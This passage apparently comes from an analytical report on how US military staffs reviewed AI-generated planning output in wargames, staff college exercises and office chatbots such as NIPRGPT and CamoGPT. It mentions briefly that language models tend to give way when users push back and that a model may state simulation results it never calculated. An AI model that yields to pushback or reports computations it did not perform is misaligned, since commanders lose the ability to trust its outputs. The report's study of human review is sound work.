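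The public accounts don't give the number of wrong figures Donovan produced, or how many the officers used before somebody noticed. The wargamers evidently caught some errors, but they were testing the tool and expected it to have faults. A staff that only wanted a movement table would have had less reason to check for errors.

### A table of guesses

Suppose three battalions drive from different camps to an assembly area near Route South Dakota, all at 30 kilometres an hour. As with the relief at the bridge, each arrival time has to allow for the length of the column, measured here in minutes from the first vehicle to the last. The guesses in this table are invented.

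| Unit | First vehicle leaves | Distance | Column time | Last vehicle arrives, calculated | Last vehicle arrives, guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st Battalion | 0400 | 90 km | 40 min | 0740 | 0740 |
| 2nd Battalion | 0500 | 105 km | 50 min | 0920 | 0850 |
| Support Battalion | 0600 | 75 km | 20 min | 0850 | 0930 |

The first vehicles of the 2nd Battalion and the Support Battalion will both reach the assembly area at 0830. The guessed times have the 2nd Battalion off the road 20 minutes before the Support Battalion appears, so a planner who relied on them wouldn't expect a traffic jam. The guesses are in the right format, none of them is absurd, and they look tidier than the calculated times because they have the battalions arriving in the order they left.

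Spot checks are also less useful when a model predicts each figure separately, because one correct row is only weak evidence that the next is correct. In a spreadsheet, one formula produces every row, so an officer who recalculates the first row and finds it correct has good reason to trust the formula in the others.

The only check left is to recalculate every row, which takes about as long as making the table. In a May 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, Barry and Wilcox estimated that a talented planner would need several hours to work out a brigade's move from an airfield to its battle positions, including fuel and ammunition.

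An easier test is to ask the tool the same question in two separate sessions. If the arrival times differ, at least one is wrong, but matching times could both be wrong, since a model can repeat a bad guess. Barry and Wilcox favoured making AI output deterministic as a remedy, so that the same input always produces the same answer. That answer will also be correct if a program with the right rules does the calculation. But if the developers merely force a language model to repeat itself, the error remains and asking twice no longer reveals it. Barry and Wilcox wrote that wargamers had validated their own version in rigorous testing, but they gave no figures.

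### Taiwan

In a national security crisis exercise on 1 July, Army strategists in their basic course had to propose an American policy in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, reported that neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered an important omission. A response to China could affect the risk of a crisis over Taiwan even if the cyber-attack was unrelated to the island.

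The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they either changed its approach or worked out their own. They could judge the tone by reading the recommendation, but they could notice that Taiwan was missing only if they thought of it themselves.

Suppose a good proposal must address ten issues, the draft covers eight, and the reviewer can also think of eight. A reviewer whose two gaps differ from the draft's will find both omissions, while one with the same gaps will find neither, despite knowing just as much. In the exercise, the students and the tool both worked from a scenario that didn't mention Taiwan, so they were likely to have the same gap.

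To catch the omission of Taiwan, the students needed a checklist written before the exercise or a view from someone who had not relied on the same papers. More careful reading would not have helped. The facilitator could see the omission because other students had made it too, and said proposals had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. Donovan therefore probably didn't cause the omission, but it also didn't correct it, though a second reader could reasonably be expected to.

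Wilcox and Metcalf concluded more broadly that generative AI can extend patterns from its training data but cannot reason abductively, by which they mean deciding in the face of the unknown. Taiwan is a poor example of this limitation because it is among the most discussed subjects in writing about China and the United States, so a model trained on large amounts of public text would have had many examples of the connection. The more likely explanation is that the scenario did not mention Taiwan and nobody asked about it.

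They also wrote that no amount of prompting would produce unforeseen insights if the model was limited, but they don't report that anyone tried. A student could have asked which other disputes with China the proposal might affect, and Donovan might well have named Taiwan. If it had, the problem would have been how the students used the tool, and routinely asking about omissions would be an easy fix.

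### "The machine said it was okay"

The team that accepted the flawed plan played on 18 July, in a game about U.S. Army Pacific for a course that trains theater army staff officers. Donovan was running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start because of lessons from earlier experiments. The team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as it was allowed to use it, still in an early phase.

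Donovan's first recommendation looked valid but did not account for limits on resources. The team noticed this flaw thirty minutes into play, but one member immediately deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf concluded that the episode delayed the necessary adjustments and nearly made the team lose the game.

The account treats the episode as evidence of both anchoring and automation bias, but these occurred at different times, if they occurred at all. Anchoring would explain the first half hour, when the team worked within the plan it had and was slow to consider others. A human colleague's first proposal could have had the same effect. Automation bias would explain the member's remark, which came after the team knew that the plan exceeded its resources. The member gave the machine's answer more weight than the evidence the team had just found.

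The case for anchoring is the weaker of the two. Wilcox and Metcalf don't say which alternatives the team considered during those 30 minutes, or how quickly a team without Donovan noticed such problems. They call this the "human-augmented" team, which suggests there was at least one other kind, but they give no comparison. Busy people may simply need half an hour to add up what a plan requires and find that they don't have it.

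The remark is stronger evidence, because it is hard to explain without some special regard for the machine, but the speaker may have been explaining why the team had accepted the plan, not arguing for keeping it. The college's researchers took it as deference. They may be right, since they were watching and could judge the speaker's tone, but Barry and Wilcox had predicted automation bias in their article two months earlier. People who expect a bias are more likely to notice it, and a colleague who quietly disagreed with the machine would have been less memorable.

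It is also unclear whether Donovan had only proposed the plan or had also been asked if it was feasible. Either way, no one had checked the plan independently. The team member was either treating a proposal as an approval or relying on an answer from the same model that had overlooked the resources.

The team as a whole found the error during play and seems to have recovered in time, but it had already accepted the plan, so this was a released error. Wilcox and Metcalf don't say how much simulated time had passed. If 30 minutes of play represented several days, a real headquarters would have discovered the shortage after its forces had started moving.

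Anchoring and automation bias need different remedies. To reduce anchoring, the team could have sketched its own plan before seeing Donovan's. That might not have prevented the remark, since a person can defer to a machine even after making a better plan. A rule for settling disagreements would be more useful against automation bias. For example, if someone shows that a plan needs six ships and the force has four, the objection would stand until somebody finds two more ships or an error in the count.

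### Thinking before prompting

Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to spend time on a problem before "running it by" generative AI, because planners who treat the output as authoritative from the start will tend to overlook whatever it leaves out. They recommend that planners use the output to look for blind spots in their own thinking, and that they see the model fail in training before using it for real plans. Planners who begin to lose their understanding of the plan should work without the tool until they understand the plan again, since a person will have to brief it and answer for the consequences.

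The best argument for planning first is that it gives the reviewer something to compare the draft with. On 18 July, a list of the available forces, ships and supplies might have been enough, because a planner who had just written it would probably have noticed within minutes that the plan required more than was available. Officers in the brigade at Fort Polk also planned first, working out the plan on a map and only then using AI to write it up.

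Barry and Wilcox also worry about staffs that use AI before thinking for themselves. They cite a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 knowledge workers, which found that generative AI shifts critical thinking from gathering information to verifying it. Officers who gather less information themselves may eventually know too little to verify what the AI gives them. However, the survey covers civilian work, and the wargames were too short to show any loss of skill.

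It's unclear whether the advice works. The organisers on 18 July had already tried a version of it by discouraging AI at the start, and the team asked for a solution at the first opportunity. A delay does little good if people don't use it to work on the problem themselves. The organisers could instead have required a written outline, with the main constraints, before anyone opened Donovan. Wilcox and Metcalf don't say whether the team had produced one.

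The advice would also have been less useful on 1 July, because students who thought about the cyber-attack for an hour before prompting would probably still have omitted Taiwan, as students seem to have done before. Planning first also anchors people to their own plans, and they may dismiss a better one from the machine.

A division's operations officer told Barry and Wilcox that in a crisis, with few people or little experience, it is often easier "to edit than create". A headquarters in that position has the most to gain from a machine's draft but is also the least able to make its own plan first. It could still spend ten minutes writing down what the plan must achieve and what resources it may use. The reviewer could then check the draft against that list, though there would be no alternative plan to compare it with.

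### What a newer model would change

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential" but say it indicates how people are likely to behave if they receive no training and the models don't improve. The models have improved, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, several times. Commercial assistants can also write and run short programs to do arithmetic, which ChatGPT could do as early as 2023. Donovan's lack of a calculator was therefore partly due to how Scale AI had set it up on a classified network, and less to a limit of language models in general.

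With a calculator, the assistant should mostly stop guessing movement times. The reviewer would still have to check the inputs, such as distance and speed, but these are few and visible, and one correct row would again be good evidence that the formula was right. The reviewer would also need to know that the tool had run the calculation, and could check this in a log. Users can do something similar by supplying the figures themselves. Students at another Army course learned to tell the model to use fixed missile tables, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

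Better maps and longer memory would help in the same way, so all three May findings concern the tool and may already be out of date. The tool also erred on 18 July when it produced a plan that ignored resources, and a newer system would probably make that error less often. But the team failed in its review when it accepted the plan, regardless of which model had written it. The scenario, the students and the tool all contributed to the Taiwan omission.

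The remark about the machine reflects how people treat the tool, and there is no obvious reason a newer model would prevent it. If anything, people have more reason to defer to a tool that is usually right. High average accuracy is a good reason to trust a plan that nobody has had time to examine, but not one that the team has already found lacks the ships it needs.

Wilcox and Metcalf used ChatGPT and Gemini to help write the article and state that they carefully reviewed the result. The text correctly names George Galdorisi as one of two people behind a book on AI in naval warfare, but the notes give his name as George Gatsoulis. A person could have made this mistake as easily as a program. Either way, the error was published, and it is the kind that the section chiefs at Fort Polk were looking for.

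### Other games at the college

The college has also used language models to run a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan (War Room, 2026). Students wrote most of their plans by hand, and instructors used the model to work out what happened when the plans met. The instructors decided the results of large battles themselves, and the model then supplied details, such as the loss of about 70% of two Chinese amphibious brigades in a southern landing.

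The reviewers knew the scenario and could decide what was true in it, which gave them an advantage over the officers who used Donovan. They found occasional hallucinations and edited them out, but they don't say how many. They considered human review a critical final step. Even a log of their edits would be hard to interpret, because instructors also changed outcomes on purpose, for instance to make students commit resources to rescuing a disabled ship.

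Some of Donovan's problems recurred with other tools. The groups began with a government-provided version of Ask Sage, which kept freezing and losing information, and then moved to commercial systems including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Players kept asking how far an aircraft carrier could travel in 72 hours and how much ammunition there was on Guam. To solve this, the instructors proposed a set of agreed figures available to everyone, which people could also use to check the model's output.

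*Agentic Warfare*, a Scale AI policy paper that cites the War College's work, calls current efforts fragmented and poorly instrumented. It recommends that every major American wargame using AI compare staffs with and without AI agents, and it lists automation bias and "false authority" among the risks. The proposal is sound, although Scale AI would benefit from more wargames that use AI. Such a comparison at the War College would have shown whether teams without Donovan noticed the resource problem sooner. The proposed measures include planning speed, the quality of courses of action and the identification of risks, but not the share of the tool's errors that the staff catches. Organisers could add that measure by saving the drafts.

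Wilcox and Pfaff announced a larger game for spring 2026, built around the newly established Western Hemisphere Command. It was meant to help set the Army's standards for evaluating generative AI. No published results have been found, so it is unclear whether those standards cover the people who check the output as well as the tools.

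## Staff college exercises

Staff colleges teach officers, mostly majors, who will soon do much of the planning in working headquarters. At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in Virginia, students used a language model more readily for work outside their specialty, where they were least able to check its answers. Exercises at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College in Kansas show how long some students spent checking AI output and what others did when they disagreed with it.

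| Exercise | Participants | Tool | Task | Checking | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine planning exercises, 2024–2025 | A small number of students, in four of five exercises | An LLM tool that could run different models | Any planning work the students chose | Left to the users | A faculty member and a graduate, from surveys and the vendor's usage data |
| Army division exercise, 2025 school year | 61 students, plus one officer who ran the higher headquarters | Vantage, an Army data platform built by Palantir | Write the higher headquarters' reports and guidance | No details published | An instructor |
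| Army intelligence exercise, published 2026 | One small group with no intelligence officer | Claude | Judge which of five plans the enemy was following | Students debated a running tracker | A student in the group and a professor |
| Army joint wargame, 12 November 2025 | 32 students in two groups | An agent on Vantage | Work out the result of each turn | Training in overriding the tool, then huddles of 60–90 seconds | Two instructors, four students and the college's press office |
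| Army course-of-action wargame, published February 2026 | A student staff of unstated size | A model similar to GPT-4.1 | Work out the result of each turn | A "gut check", then questions and reruns | An instructor and two students |

Nearly everyone who described these exercises had taught, taken or helped build them. None of them published a count of the errors in the drafts.

### Asking outside one's specialty

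An Army artillery officer at the Marine college told Chapa and Cantu that he was much more eager to use the tool when an exercise gave him a job outside his field, such as planning supply. He expected it to know the basics of an unfamiliar field better than the advanced parts of his own. That is a sensible reason to use it, but an artillery officer is also less likely to notice a wrong answer about supply than one about artillery.

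The students knew that language models hallucinate, and Chapa and Cantu think this is one reason the students preferred to use the tool outside their own fields. If so, this knowledge led them to ask questions where they would have the most trouble spotting a hallucination.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. An officer asks the tool 40 questions, 10 in their own field and 30 outside it, and 10% of the answers are wrong in both groups. The officer catches 80% of the errors in their own field but only 20% of the others. On average, 2.6 errors get through, 2.4 of them from outside the officer's field. With 30 questions in their own field and 10 outside it, only 1.4 would get through.

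The artillery officer's reasoning could cancel this out. If the tool is wrong only 5% of the time on the basic questions that a newcomer asks, the first officer also lets through 1.4 errors. Whether it is safe to use the tool this way therefore depends on its error rate on easy questions and on how well people check. Chapa and Cantu measured neither, and write that the college never judged success by whether the plans were free of flaws.

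In the largest exercise, at the end of the year, many students worked in their own specialties. They felt little need to consult the tool and often found its output redundant when they used it. This is mildly reassuring about accuracy, because an expert who calls an answer redundant has presumably compared it with their own knowledge and found nothing badly wrong. A newcomer asking the same question would probably have received a sound answer too. But the students best able to check the tool's output rarely did so, because they had little reason to use the tool.

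These students may also have used the tool less for other reasons. The final staffs were much larger, so students had more colleagues to ask, and Chapa and Cantu found that they naturally turned to one another to settle questions. Many had also become frustrated because they couldn't get useful products from it. Those who kept using it in the later planning steps rated its answers more highly, but they may have been the better prompters. A user's rating of an answer in an unfamiliar field is also weak evidence that the answer was right.

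The best direct evidence that expertise matters for review comes from a different Marine school, the Expeditionary Warfare School, which teaches more junior officers. Aich's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* describes an elective in which students built their own AI planning tools for use in exercises in early 2026. Students with a weaker grasp of planning often struggled to recognise bad output, some of which looked polished and tactically plausible but had serious flaws. Stronger planners quickly spotted invented information and weak assumptions.

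Aich compared good planners with weaker ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing people inside and outside their specialties. She also led the elective, gives no counts, and observed 23 volunteers, of whom 13 finished. Still, one would expect this pattern if reviewers need to know what a correct product looks like. It also fits a case in the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, in which an AI tool based a doctrine test question on an outdated manual and the error came to light only because of who was writing the test.

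One of the student tools at Aich's school cut the time to draw command-and-control diagrams from hours to 20 to 30 minutes. Teams used the time saved to present several complete options instead of one. This may well have improved the discussion, but it also created more to check, as did the far larger number of options the Air Force's tools produced.

A simple remedy is to have a logistician review any supply answers an artillery officer gets from the tool, but this was hard in the Marine college's early exercises because the teams were small and many people were in unfamiliar jobs. Chapa and Cantu instead recommend that all team members compare their own analysis with the machine's at every step, which would also get experts to use the tool more.

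### Twenty pages instead of three

A division in an exercise needs a higher headquarters, normally played by people, to send it orders and reports about the enemy. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the instructor Thad Weist, describes a two-week exercise at the Army college in which a language model wrote most of the output of the corps above the division. The 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division, which had to cross a river. A single Medical Service officer with limited experience of targeting or planning intelligence collection ran the corps headquarters.

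The officer's system drew on Army doctrine, the corps's original order and the division's briefing slides. It wrote daily updates on three divisions, reports of damage to the enemy, and new complications such as a mass migration behind the division's lines. When a neighbouring division fell 12 hours behind in the exercise, the system produced two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open between the divisions.

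In earlier years, the intelligence and executive summaries had rarely exceeded three pages. With the model they averaged 20. The students' reading time depends on how full the pages were, which Weist doesn't say. In the college's November 2025 wargame, a page held roughly 670 words. At that density and a pace of 200 words a minute, three pages take 10 minutes to read and 20 pages take 67, so each summary added

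$$\frac{17 \times 670}{200} \approx 57 \text{ minutes}$$

for every person who read all of it. If all 61 students did, one summary cost the division about 58 hours of staff time. They probably divided it up, as real staffs do, but then fewer people were in a position to notice that page 4 contradicted page 17.

Checking a summary against its sources takes longer than reading it. If it takes ten minutes to check a page, the officer running the corps would have needed half an hour for an old summary and more than three hours for a new one. The new summary would also contain nearly seven times as many errors if the error rate per page were the same. Weist doesn't say how the officer checked the summaries or whether anyone else checked them.

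The longer summaries covered more, including guidance on reallocating air support and an updated commander's intent, which the brigade staff at Fort Polk refused to let AI write. Real corps headquarters also send out long documents, so finding the important paragraph in a long summary may be good practice.

The officer also fed the generated summaries back into the system as reference material. By the third day the system was forecasting the enemy's order of march, speed and objectives five days ahead. Reusing summaries this way would be risky in a working headquarters. Suppose Monday's summary wrongly reports that an enemy bridging company was destroyed, and Tuesday's concludes that the enemy can't cross the river. An officer who checks Tuesday's summary against its references will find that Monday's supports it. The officer has to go back to the original report to find the mistake, and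 by Friday four summaries may repeat it.

Feeding the model's summaries back into it is easier to defend in an exercise, because the higher headquarters is allowed to invent events. If the model invents an enemy rocket battery, the battery becomes part of the scenario, and the earlier summaries help keep later reports consistent with it. But the model's forecasts are then weak evidence that it can predict an enemy, since the same system also wrote the reports on what the enemy did.

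Weist calls the effect a "non-SME multiplier" (SME means subject matter expert) because it let an officer without the relevant expertise produce guidance on fires and intelligence. Elsewhere in the article, he warns that plausible but false damage reports could go unnoticed, that officers short of time could accept them uncritically, and that the results could be "voluminous but shallow". He does not report that any of these happened in the exercise.

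The college has people who could have checked the summaries. Two warrant officers who specialise in targeting coached students during a division exercise there in March 2025, according to Army University's *Practicum prepares students for division assignments in large scale combat operations* (2025). Neither account makes clear whether this was part of the exercise that Weist describes. An hour of a targeting specialist's time each day would probably have improved the accuracy of the damage reports more than several hours of the Medical Service officer's time.

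### An argument about bridging equipment

Other students at the Army college had no intelligence officer, and one aim of their mission analysis test, which Small Wars Journal reported in April 2026, was to see whether an AI agent could fill that gap. The two-person AI team took two hours, while the human staff took about five. The AI team spent one hour setting up the agents and one generating the products, which leaves no separate time for checking them.

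A group that used Claude put much more effort into disagreeing with it. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes an exercise in which students received 40 injects, the scripted reports that drive the scenario, and had to decide which of five plans the enemy was following. The group gave Claude the scenario documents and told it to cite its sources and to ask when information was missing or contradictory. After each inject, Claude reported what the new information implied. About every ten injects, it also produced a spreadsheet that the students could debate.

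This arrangement made review easier than a single final report would have, because the students could see how Claude had used each piece of evidence. They noticed that Claude gave less weight than they did to the enemy's bridging equipment on one route. Bridging equipment is scarce, and an army that sends a lot of it along a route probably means to cross a river there in strength.

After all 40 injects, Claude put the chance of an envelopment at Lop Buri, on another route, at 60–65%. It gave 30–35% to an attack at Tak Fa, on the route with the bridging equipment. Taking the middle of each range, the odds were 62.5 to 32.5 in favour of Lop Buri. If the students thought the equipment was twice as strong a sign of Tak Fa as Claude did, their odds would have been 62.5 to 65, making Tak Fa slightly more likely. A disagreement about one piece of evidence could therefore have changed the answer.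 (The percentages are text from a language model, which may not have calculated anything, and the students' own estimate isn't public.)

The students could have told Claude to change the weight, but they let the disagreement stand to see whether later evidence supported them or Claude. That was a good decision for a class, because correcting Claude would have made its later reports reflect the students' view and removed the contrast. Arguing with Claude, as the group did on other points, would also have been a weak test of who was right, because language models often give way when a user pushes back.

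Noll and McConnell don't report which plan the enemy was following, so readers can't tell who had weighed the bridging equipment better. The gap may have narrowed by the end. In its final report, Claude listed the equipment first among its evidence for Tak Fa and noted that an enemy would not attach a bridging battalion to an attack meant only to hold defenders in place.

A working staff can also leave a disagreement open, but only until the commander has to place the reserves. Until then, it would help to show the commander both estimates and the piece of evidence that explains the difference. Claude's report came close to this in a section on conflicting indicators, and it advised both threatened divisions to prepare for the main attack. Which estimate is right matters less if the commander has enough forces to follow that advice.

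### Ninety seconds to check a turn

*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written by two instructors and four students and published in Small Wars Journal, describes a November 2025 wargame in which two groups of 16 student officers fought a simulated campaign in the Indo-Pacific. The students first had two hours of training on AI basics, writing prompts and overriding the output, so they knew in advance that they might have to overrule the AI. Each turn, they entered their units' tasks and locations in a spreadsheet, and an AI agent worked out what happened.

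The agent's answers ran to 800–1,200 words, or about a page and a half according to Hauck (2026) in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*. The officers then held a "validation huddle" of 60 to 90 seconds. At 200 words a minute, an answer takes four to six minutes to read, so nobody could have read it carefully from start to finish in the huddle.

The officers may have read the answer beforehand, since a turn took 15–25 minutes, or they may have split it between them. Each answer had separate, fixed parts for losses, positions, supplies and intelligence. If six officers had split the answer, each would have had 130 to 200 words to read, which is feasible in 90 seconds. Splitting the answer catches errors within a part better than contradictions between parts, such as a ship listed as sunk under losses but still delivering fuel under supplies.

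The students did make corrections:

- They made the enemy more lethal when the model underestimated the density of its missile salvos.
- They lowered optimistic results by checking them against tables of hit probabilities.
- They stopped the model from moving supply bases that nobody had ordered to move.
- They reminded the model of the situation when the game outgrew its context window.

The first two corrections went against the students' own side. Officers testing their own plan have a motive to accept good news about it, so these corrections are better evidence of honest review than corrections in their favour would have been. The agent used the same tables, so checking its work against them couldn't reveal mistakes in the tables. The participants don't report how many corrections the officers made, or how many optimistic results they let through.

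A huddle couldn't check some of the output. The participants write that each turn included hundreds of "monte carlo" iterations, making nine turns equivalent to 900. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the same battle many times with different random numbers. A program can do that, but a language model can also write down an average loss of 25% and a standard deviation of 5% without running the simulation, much as Donovan guessed movement times. The participants don't mention a log that would show which happened.

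In the sixth turn, the agent reported a critical fuel shortfall at a staging base that the supply planners hadn't noticed. It may well have been right, and the planners could have confirmed the shortfall by dividing the fuel in stock by daily consumption. If they did, the warning was a useful catch, but if they accepted it because it sounded plausible, they may have rerouted tankers unnecessarily.

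The participants also claim that groups with AI identified 40% more risks and branches than groups working by hand, but the AI groups had more chances to find them because they played more turns. The published account gives nine turns in under three hours with AI, against one or two by hand. If nine is the total for both AI groups, as the wording suggests, each played four or five turns. That is a little over twice as many as the fastest manual groups, rather than the fivefold gain in the account. Even at that lower figure, the AI groups would have found fewer risks and branches per turn than the manual groups.

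Hauck quotes Captain Regina Ebell, one of the students who built the agent, as saying that she learned not to accept the first answer. The college had clearly taught people to be sceptical. (Hauck's own article describes the agent's capacity of 128,000 tokens, or fragments of text, as 128,000 "data points", a mistake that a reader has to know something about language models to catch.)

### When the staff gave way

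*Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal in February 2026 by Weist and two students, describes a wargame in which the staff doubted the AI model at first but later changed their minds. The staff were comparing two courses of action. For the first, they gave the model a detailed list of every friendly action, and the results consistently favoured the friendly side, so people often had to step in. For the second, they ran two agents side by side, one with a detailed list and the other with a short prompt about the main effort. The short prompt gave far more realistic results.

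Weist and the students concluded that too much detail had kept the model from reasoning for itself. A simpler explanation is that the long prompts described the friendly side's actions at length and the enemy's hardly at all. They could have tested this by adding an equally detailed list of enemy actions. They relied on the staff's own judgment of realism, which is reasonable for spotting a wild result but can't show that the results that seemed realistic were right.

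In the third turn, a battalion of three companies had to hold more than five enemy companies in place. The model's output showed the friendly force keeping 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%, which the staff thought too optimistic. When they asked why, the model's explanation was that the friendly force had air support, attack helicopters and artillery, all fully available. The planners realised they had been assuming much weaker support. When they reran the turn with less support, the friendly force's remaining combat power dropped each time.

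According to Small Wars Journal, this proved that the model's logic was sound. The reruns do show that its answers moved in the right direction. But a model that was far too optimistic throughout could have produced the same pattern, as the invented last column shows:

| Close air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left, according to the model | Invented true value, 20 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
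| Effective | Effective | 75% | 55% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% | 50% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% | 45% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% | 35% |

The drops from row to row are identical in both columns. To check the 75% figure, the staff needed a source outside the system, such as an artillery officer's estimate or a hand calculation from the doctrinal tables the model was supposed to have used.

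The staff may still have been right to defer to the model, because it had found a real gap in its own reasoning, and changing one's mind for a good reason isn't automation bias. But it changed its mind more readily than its experience justified. The same wargame had already shown that the model could favour the friendly side, and students in the November wargame had to correct results that were too optimistic. An optimistic result from such a model deserves more suspicion than a pessimistic one, even when it comes with a good explanation.

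Weist and the students nevertheless recommend using the model to critique friendly plans because, they say, it has no friendly bias. That may be true with the short prompts, but their results with the detailed ones show that the model's bias depends heavily on how people write the request.

### What classrooms can show about working staffs

The groups in these exercises were small. The 32 students in the November wargame were about 3% of the Army college's class of 2026, which had 951 graduates (Hauck, 2026, *Commander emphasizes influence of a field grade officer at CGSOC graduation*). Experience with AI also varied within the class. Another 130 students took a new AI elective in the spring of 2026, and nearly two thirds of them had little or no experience using AI in operational work (Hauck, 2026, *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*). The instructors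 expect the number of graduates with AI skills to nearly triple the following year, so the next classes may check drafts differently.

Staff college exercises may understate how well working staffs check AI-generated work, because students often do jobs they haven't trained for. A working headquarters usually has an intelligence officer to read the intelligence summary. But headquarters also have vacancies and night shifts, which narrow the difference, and a section without its expert is the one most likely to use AI.

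Other differences make students look better. They have instructors in the room, recent training and no enemy. Major Mark Marten took part in Eagle Adler, an exercise with German officers at the Army college in April 2026. He said it was probably the only opportunity they would have to "calmly plan through very complex problems". The students there used AI to produce planning documents, but *Acetate, AI, and doctrine* (Hauck, 2026) doesn't mention how they checked them. Students trying out a new tool also expect it to have faults, as the officers who tested Donovan did.

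These differences have opposing effects, so a detection rate measured in a classroom could be too high or too low for a brigade staff. Nobody has published such a rate. The kinds of error should carry over to the field better. A model that favours the friendly side in a Kansas classroom will probably do so in the field if it gets a similar prompt. The limits on reading also carry over, since a tired staff won't read 1,200 words in 90 seconds if rested students can't.

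It is harder to generalise about what staffs choose to use AI for. Student staffs used a model to assess how their courses of action would turn out, whereas Breaking Defense reported that the brigade at Fort Polk kept AI out of developing courses of action. Students can try things that a commander would forbid, which is part of what a college is for. Yandura (2025) reports in *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* that the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, part of the same college, taught a three-day AI module in July 2025 and planned to use AI next in its main operational exercise. No results from that exercise have turned up.

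*Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), written by two of the Army college's instructors, reports that instructors there tell students to watch for "drift" and hallucination and to understand a tool's design well enough to recognise them. Instructors could also tell students afterwards what the students had missed, because somebody usually knows the answer in a scripted exercise. Whoever wrote the 40 injects presumably knew whether the attack was coming at Lop Buri or Tak Fa. A working staff finds out only when the enemy moves, and if the enemy changes its plan before then, the staff may never learn whether its estimate was right.

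## NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and other assistants in daily office work

Far more people in the American armed forces have used AI for memos, summaries and forms than have used it in exercises. Since 2024 the Pentagon has given them several chatbots, including the Air Force's NIPRGPT, the Army's CamoGPT and, since December 2025, GenAI.mil. Officials have told users of all three to check the output. They have published many figures on the number of users and a few on hours saved, but the most concrete account of what reviewers kept and rejected comes from the people who write the Army's manuals.

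### An experiment with 700,000 users

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT in June 2024. It ran on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, and answered questions, wrote text and accepted uploaded files. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, leaders wanted to give troops an approved tool so they wouldn't put sensitive data into commercial ones. The Air Force built it from customised versions of public models but never disclosed which ones.

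Before GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbots drew on users' own documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The program searches a set of documents for passages that seem relevant to a question, then gives them to the language model along with the question. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, a defense official said users of the earlier tools created these sets themselves or shared them within a group. He thought this worked well because people could choose accurate documents for their purpose. This approach also makes review easier, since the user already has the source. But if the program finds a rule on page 12 and misses the exception on page 40, the answer will be wrong even though it matches the retrieved passage.

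In DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*, Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, named three main uses: summarising documents, drafting them and helping to write code. Code is probably the easiest of the three for a non-expert to check. A pilot who has the chatbot write a script to add up flying hours can run it on last month's records and see whether the total is right. To check a summary properly, the pilot has to do the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

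Bullock called NIPRGPT "at its heart, a research experiment". The lessons she listed after five months were that people were excited about the tool, kept asking for more features, and needed more computing power than the department had. In March 2025 her colleague Courtney Klement described a more ambitious aim. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Tailoring Generative AI*, she said that the laboratory's secure platform was gathering data on how users interacted with AI and how AI affected their decisions. The second of these is hard to learn from chats alone, because they don't show what the user would have decided without the tool. Klement reported no findings. (A note under the article discloses that NIPRGPT helped to create it, without saying which parts.)

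More than 80,000 people in the Air Force and Space Force had tried NIPRGPT within three months, and more than 700,000 across the Pentagon had used it by the time it ended. These figures don't measure whether users checked its output. An officer who logged in once out of curiosity and an officer who sent out a hundred summaries without reading them each count as one user.

User counts are a poor measure even of how much people use these assistants. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said there had been just 80,000 AI users in December 2025. By then 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT alone. Michael may have been counting only current users. The Army had blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over concerns about cybersecurity and data, so some of the 700,000 could no longer use it.

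### What happened to the chats

The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026, but after GenAI.mil launched on 9 December 2025, it moved the closure up to 31 December. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* describes a memo telling staff that users would lose access to their chat histories and workspaces, and that their uploaded files would not move to GenAI.mil automatically. The Air Force told users to save anything important themselves but gave them no export tool.

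The memo also said that official products made with NIPRGPT should already be in the Air Force's official repositories. A repository normally holds the finished document, but NIPRGPT's draft was in the chat. Users who had not saved the chat could therefore no longer compare the two to see what they had changed.

The Air Force may still have the chats. A spokesperson said the service had collected real-world usage data, which shaped the Pentagon's wider strategy for generative AI, and was still finalising its plan for the stored data under existing records rules. "Usage data" could mean full conversations or only counts of logins and prompts, so the laboratory may still have the data it needs to study how people checked their drafts. No published evaluation of NIPRGPT has turned up. The spokesperson called its insights "foundational" for later guardrails but didn't say what they were.

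### CamoGPT and the expert who validates

The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center developed CamoGPT and first deployed it in the spring of 2024. It had 75,000 users by August 2025, according to Comanse (2025) in *Army Intelligence*. The team of about ten people hosted open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral on both unclassified and classified networks, rather than training its own. Aidan Doyle, one of the team's engineers, said that a model made for the Army would be much better at recognising Army acronyms and basing its advice on doctrine. Users in 2025 therefore had reason to check how CamoGPT interpreted acronyms and whether its advice followed doctrine.

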